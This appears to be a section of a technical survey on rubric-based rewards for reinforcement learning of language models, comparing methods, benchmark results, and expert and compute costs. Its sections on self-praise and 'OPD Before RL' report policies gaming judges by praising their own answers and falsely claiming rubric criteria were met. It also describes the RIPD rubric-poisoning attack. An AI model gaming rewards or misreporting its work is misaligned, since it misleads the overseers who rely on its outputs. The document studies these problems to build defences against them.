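Before introducing its method, *MetaRubric* examines ordinary GRPO using a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The panel's scores fell while the training reward rose, whether the training judge was GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini. The panel did not grade the policies trained with *MetaRubric*'s own method. GPT-5.5 graded those alone, except on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers.

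The next table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter policies. The HealthBench-Hard column covers only accuracy, and MMOral-OPG consists of questions about dental X-rays. The scores for the unchanged rubric are calculated from the drops that the researchers report.

| Training | PubMedQA | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO, static | 72.4 | 10.56 | 23.18 |
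| Dr. GRPO | 76.6 | 13.28 | 25.72 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| MetaRubric, rubric and weights unchanged | n/a | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| New policy trained on the final rubric | n/a | 9.04 | 21.78 |

*MetaRubric* clearly beat static GRPO, but Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, did almost as well. A better update rule may therefore provide much of the same benefit without revising the rubric.

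The last row is the most direct evidence on whether the revised rubric was better. The new policy scored lower than one trained with static GRPO, and slightly lower than *MetaRubric* with its rubric unchanged, so the final rubric was apparently no better than the original for training from the beginning. Yet revising and reweighting the rubric during training added 3.17 and 4.40 points over leaving it unchanged. Each result comes from one training run, so chance may explain part of these differences. If the pattern is real, the revisions helped because they suited the policy at the time. A new policy trained on the final rubric has different weaknesses, so the right test would be to branch from the current policy, as Tian and colleagues did.

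### High benchmark scores and weak policies

It would be much cheaper to test a revised rubric on a benchmark of answers whose quality is already known. The appendix to RACE suggests that this is a poor way to decide whether to accept it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues list RewardBench 2 scores for seven of the reward methods whose policies they compare:

| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | Average policy score |
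|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a reward model without rubrics | 86.4 | 63.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 56.1 | 70.8 |
| RACE | 49.2 | 73.0 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 71.3 |
| RLCER | 45.0 | 68.6 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 71.0 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 70.1 |

Skywork was by far the best at recognizing good answers but trained the weakest policy. Rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers, yet the policy trained with them finished within three points of the best. The correlation between the columns is −0.72, but without Skywork it is 0.28, which means little with six methods.

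One likely reason is that a benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy keeps producing new ones and repeats whatever the reward overrates. The subjects also differ, since RewardBench 2 includes safety and factuality, while the policy tests cover mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Two reasoning tests, BBH and ZebraLogic, account for almost three fifths of the gap between Skywork and RACE. The table therefore shows that a high RewardBench 2 score doesn't guarantee a good policy, but not that the benchmark is useless for predicting results on open-ended tasks.

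Benchmark scores also depend on the judge that applies the rubric. When GPT-5.4 replaced Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, RACE's score rose from 49.2 to 65.7, a far larger change than its 3.2-point lead over EvoLM. In *Rubrics on Trial*, the gain over one-pass rubrics on JudgeBench was 11.5 points with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge but only 3.1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A developer should therefore test a revision with the judge that will apply it during training.

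A harmful revision can also leave benchmark scores intact. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues describes an attack called RIPD that makes small, natural-looking edits to a rubric. The edits reduced accuracy in a targeted subject by up to 27.9 percent while benchmark performance held steady. If developers use the altered rubric to label training data, the trained model picks up the bias, and restoring the original rubric does not remove it.

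### A stable layer beneath a changing one

The survey also describes JADE, an evaluation framework that combines fixed and changing standards for tasks with many valid answers. Its first layer applies the same predefined evaluation skills to every answer. Its second layer checks the particular claims in each answer and makes credit depend on the evidence behind them. Chen, Han and colleagues present JADE as a sign that such hybrids can work, since the first layer keeps the evaluation reproducible and the second adapts to answers that no fixed list could anticipate.

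In training, the stable layer could contain the five original chest-pain criteria and the changing layer newer ones, such as a criterion against false drug warnings. If the judge also stays the same, scores on the stable layer can be compared between step 100 and step 1,000. A drop in these scores means the policy has begun to neglect a basic requirement. But the stable layer cannot show further improvement once every answer meets all five criteria, and it never detects faults that its criteria don't cover.

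The changing layer can detect such faults and give GRPO score differences to learn from. Because its criteria change, its average score is of little use for measuring progress. Comparing two checkpoints on this layer requires grading both models' stored answers with the same version of the criteria.

The changing layer's total weight needs a limit, because newer criteria can outweigh the stable ones, as may have happened when Tian and colleagues adapted RLER to scripts. If the stable layer is part of the reward, the policy can also learn to exploit it, so a rising score may reflect the judge's mistakes. A developer could keep some of the stable criteria out of training and have a different judge apply them at regular intervals. The policy would get no direct reward for meeting these criteria, so they would be a more independent check on whether the revisions help.

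## How much expert and model effort it takes

In most of the systems described so far, a language model finds the criteria that have stopped working. People can also do this between training stages, as Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group and Zhejiang University did in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). They built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people, some by language models, and some by both together.

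### A rule against self-praise

In the early stages, which covered only a few skills, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, for instance by praising its own answer. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of the line "The following advice is the most relevant", which often leads the judge to give credit for relevance.

Huang and colleagues found such tricks by examining the policy's outputs after the early runs, especially outputs with unusually high rewards. They sorted the recurring patterns and wrote a rule against two of them, praise for the user's question and praise for the answer itself. An answer that opens with "This is a great question" breaks the rule, and so does one with a note saying that the answer is well structured. "Physics is an objective science" is allowed because it evaluates neither the question nor the answer. Any answer that breaks the rule scores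 zero, however good the rest of it is.

The rule applied in all later stages. Huang and colleagues report that it prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, so they could train for longer, but they give no figures for this effect. The model's average score on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, rose from 65.3 before training to 70.5 after it. That gain reflects the whole method, not just this rule.

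This revision needed little expertise, since anyone can recognize self-praise and one rule covers every prompt. The rule also still applies after the policy stops breaking it, whereas RLER deletes a criterion against a fault once no answer has that fault. However, the rule gives no signal if every answer in a group contains self-praise, because they all score zero. It can also make mistakes, because the instructions Huang and colleagues print are for a language model, although they call the rule a deterministic filter.

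A policy can also learn a variant that such a rule misses. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one policy's answers increasingly included false claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. To measure the effect, the researchers searched for phrases typical of these claims and had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, quoting supporting text for each criterion. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 41.2 percent of the groups had full marks for all eight answers. Some of this apparent saturation may have come from the false claims.

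If people have to look for new tricks after every training stage, their workload grows with each one. The standard remedy for an exploited reward model is to collect fresh human feedback at intervals. *CARE* describes this as costly and slow, and proposes updating the rubric automatically.

### What expert rubrics cost

Criteria about medicine, law or chemistry need more specialized writers than a rule against self-praise does. The training sets that Rezaei and colleagues used for OnlineRubrics contain 15,528 human-written criteria for 1,500 everyday prompts, or about 10 per prompt, and 33,554 for 1,864 expert prompts, or about 18 per prompt. The method then adds its own criteria to these.

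Several benchmarks give an idea of the labor involved. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that a scientist, financier or consultant might give a junior colleague. *PLawBench* (2026) and *LexRubric* (2026) cover legal work, and *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) covers finance.

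| Source | Scale | Time or pay | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | 20 rubrics, 8,316 criteria | several weeks per rubric | an author of each paper helps write its rubric |
| Wang and colleagues | 80 tasks, about 2,450 criteria | 10 to 20 hours per task | reviewers approve each stage |
| *PLawBench* | 39 legal experts | 3 hours and over 100 yuan per question | 17 senior experts lead the checking |
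| *LexRubric* | 12,337 criteria | $44 to $74 per expert per question | three rounds by different experts |
| *FinEvo-Bench* | 20 rubrics, each for six tasks | about 1,200 hours in all | two experts per rubric |

Most of these figures include work other than writing criteria. The 38 professionals who worked for Wang and colleagues also devised the tasks and graded three answers to each, without help from language models. Their total time comes to 20 to 40 minutes per criterion. The hours for *FinEvo-Bench* include collecting cases and removing personal details from them.

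A rough estimate based on *LexRubric* is that a criterion costs about $7 to $12, including its share of the reference answer, if all three experts are paid for each question. At that price, the 33,554 expert criteria in the OnlineRubrics training set would cost $230,000 to $390,000. The true figure could be very different, because scientists' pay differs from lawyers' and the OnlineRubrics criteria may have had fewer rounds of review.

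Hourly rates can also be much higher. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that legal experts recruited through Snorkel AI typically earned $100 to $150 an hour for applying rubrics and comparing answers. At those rates, 10 to 20 hours of work on one task would cost $1,000 to $3,000.

Developers must also find people who can do the work. *Xpertbench* (2026) required candidates to have at least three years of professional experience, pass an exam in their field, and then complete trial work that a senior expert reviewed.

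In all these cases, the experts prepared rubrics for testing models. *FinEvo-Bench* finalized each rubric before its experiments began. The figures therefore show how much effort it takes to prepare a good starting rubric, not to revise it throughout a training run.

### What human writing bought

Rezaei and colleagues also trained policies on the same prompts with rubrics that o3-mini had written, without adding any criteria during training. The comparison shows what the human writing gained:

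| Prompts and measure | Model-written rubrics | Human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday: rubric score | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Everyday: win rate | 52.8 | 62.2 |
| Everyday: AlpacaEval | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Everyday: AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Everyday: Arena-Hard | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| Expert: rubric score | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Expert: win rate | 46.4 | 51.8 |
| Expert: GPQA-Diamond | 36.6 | 36.2 |
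| Expert: GSM8K | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Human rubrics did better on seven of the nine measures. Their lead of 6.9 points on AlpacaEval disappears after the correction for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. The rubric scores are also somewhat biased toward the human rubrics, because the same kind of annotators wrote both those rubrics and the test criteria. The win rates are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a rubric.

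OnlineRubrics adds model-written criteria to human rubrics during training. On AlpacaEval, this raised scores at least as much as replacing model-written rubrics with human ones did, with or without the correction for length.

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a model did slightly better than human rubric writers, but only when it had reference answers to work from. Expert knowledge can therefore come from a good reference answer instead of an expert's list of criteria, though an expert may still have to write that answer. *LexRubric* pays experts to write both the answers and the criteria.

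*RubricHub* (2026) writes rubrics automatically by combining criteria from several models, basing some of them on actual answers, and making them progressively harder. With these rubrics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.2. This result doesn't show whether human rubrics for the same prompts would have done better. A high HealthBench score also doesn't rule out other losses, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with a policy trained on criteria from the same collection.

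Developers can also combine expert and model rubric writing. EvoRubrics improved on all four of its tests only when physicians' rubrics guided the model it trained to write rubrics.

### Counting model calls

Model effort is easier to count than expert effort. Chen and colleagues, whose RACE method trains its own rubric writer, list the model calls for each update in an appendix. With 64 prompts and eight answers to each, a policy update requires 512 answers, 64 rubrics and 512 judge calls. A rubric update reuses stored answers but requires 512 candidate rubrics and 1,024 judge calls, because the judge scores two answers under each rubric.

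RACE's full run had 500 policy updates and 200 rubric updates, which together used about 461,000 judge calls and 134,000 rubrics. Rubric updates were 29 percent of all updates but used 44 percent of the judge calls. EvoLM had 500 updates of each kind. If each of its rubric updates used as many judge calls as one of RACE's, it needed about 768,000 judge calls in total.

The next table compares several designs, each for 64 prompts with eight answers each. The row for separate scoring assumes 18 criteria per prompt, the average in Rezaei and colleagues' expert set. The OnlineRubrics row uses eight answers per prompt instead of the original 16.

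| Design | Rubrics or sets of new criteria written | Judge calls | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rubric, all criteria in one call | 0 | 512 | 0 |
| Static rubric, one call per criterion | 0 | 9,216 | 0 |
| OnlineRubrics, eight pairs per prompt | 512 | 512 | 64 to merge criteria, 512 for control answers |
| RACE, policy update | 64 | 512 | 0 |
| RACE, rubric update | 512 | 1,024 | 0 |
| RLCER | 512 | 4,096 | 512 to check final answers |

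Scoring every criterion separately can add far more model calls than revising the rubric does. RLCER also takes a lot of compute because the judge applies each of eight rubrics to each of eight answers.

Cost depends on the model used as well as on these counts. RACE uses a model with 1.7 billion parameters for every judge call, while OnlineRubrics uses o3-mini for its 512 comparisons. Separate calls also repeat most of their text, which providers can store and reuse at a discount. Wang and colleagues estimate that this can cut a judge's cost to as little as a tenth when most of the cost comes from reading input.

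The choice of judge can matter even more. Wang and colleagues compared judges by how well their verdicts matched those of professionals and how evenly they treated answers from different models. GPT-OSS-120B on its low setting scored only 1.5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and grading the same material cost $0.50 instead of $41.46. A developer could switch to the cheaper judge and make many more calls for the same money, provided it is as reliable on the answers that appear in training.

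For long tasks, judging can become the main expense. Starace and colleagues check each criterion separately against the paper and the submitted code, which costs about $66 per submission with o3-mini. At that price, grading 512 answers for a single policy update would cost about $34,000. Checking only the code, without running it or comparing the results, costs about $10 per submission.

Testing a revision takes more work. Huang and colleagues ran ablation studies on every set of rubrics before using it in their training pipeline. If each study involves even a short training run, testing the rubrics could easily take more computing than writing them.

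### What seems to need an expert

Experts are most clearly useful for deciding what matters. In *LexRubric*, they agreed on standards for recurring requirements before writing criteria for particular questions. The rubrics in *FinEvo-Bench* penalize guarantees about investment returns or credit approval, and decisions that go beyond the model's professional role. If two answers handle such a point the same way, comparing them won't show that the rubric needs to cover it.

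Reviewers marked 41.4 percent of the criteria that professionals wrote for *ProfBench* as needing improvement at some stage. Yet when two more annotators with the same expertise checked whether answers met the finished criteria, agreement was excellent (0.912, where 1 is perfect). This suggests that writing a good criterion is harder than applying one, though some of the reviewers' corrections may have been minor.

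A language model can still help detect when a rubric omits something important. A developer could regularly have strong models compare answers from the trained and untrained models with and without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and call in an expert when the two results differ. The expert would decide whether the rubric is missing a requirement or the judges prefer shorter answers.

Experts also help establish what is true. Rezaei and colleagues use the example of testing for carbon dioxide, which turns limewater milky. They describe the remark "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable quality that the initial rubric fails to reward. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on this remark would reward a mistake. They treat another remark, that the white solid dissolves slightly in acidic conditions, as unnecessary, but a chemist might keep it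 because excess carbon dioxide makes the liquid clear again. A model can easily detect that only one answer contains each remark, but it needs knowledge of chemistry to decide how much credit the remark deserves.

Search can supply much of this knowledge when the facts are public, as it did for DR Tulu's initial criteria. It helps less with facts that are not public. For example, Starace and colleagues needed the papers' original authors to clarify details the papers left open.

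### What a model can do

Models are well suited to spotting differences between answers because the evidence is in the text, and the criteria that OnlineRubrics drew from such differences improved the policy. Models can also look for duplicate criteria. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash search EvoLM's rubrics for pairs of criteria where meeting one largely meant meeting the other. It found such pairs in 16 to 28 percent of the rubrics, depending on the training step. But models miss some duplicates, as the glyoxal example showed.

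Models can also do most of the grading once the criteria are finished. Starace and colleagues found that grading one replication attempt took an expert tens of hours. Their o3-mini judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 against expert verdicts, where 1 is perfect and random verdicts score 0.49. This is good enough to make testing practical, but training gives a policy many chances to exploit the judge's remaining errors.

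### Having experts approve the changes

Experts can also check criteria that a model has drafted. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a senior auditor wrote example rubrics for the main areas of auditing, and an AI model extended their structure to the remaining tasks. Certified accountants then checked the rubrics against several models' submissions and revised them. The whole benchmark, including its tasks and reference answers, took auditors just over 1,100 hours.

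Checking rubrics against actual submissions is a sensible precaution, because human reviewers who only read a rubric may miss harmful criteria, as the models in *Rubrics on Trial* did.

*FinancialAuditBench* used this procedure to prepare a test, but a training run can produce far more criteria. OnlineRubrics adds about eight criteria each time it visits a prompt. Three passes through the 1,864 expert prompts would add about 45,000, more than the experts originally wrote. Reviewing each for one minute would take about 750 hours, and a minute is hardly enough to compare a criterion with several answers.

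Sharing a rubric between prompts takes much less work. For example, the shared version of RARE revises each rubric only five times in a run, so an expert could examine every change. However, it scored about two points lower than the best version with separate rubrics.
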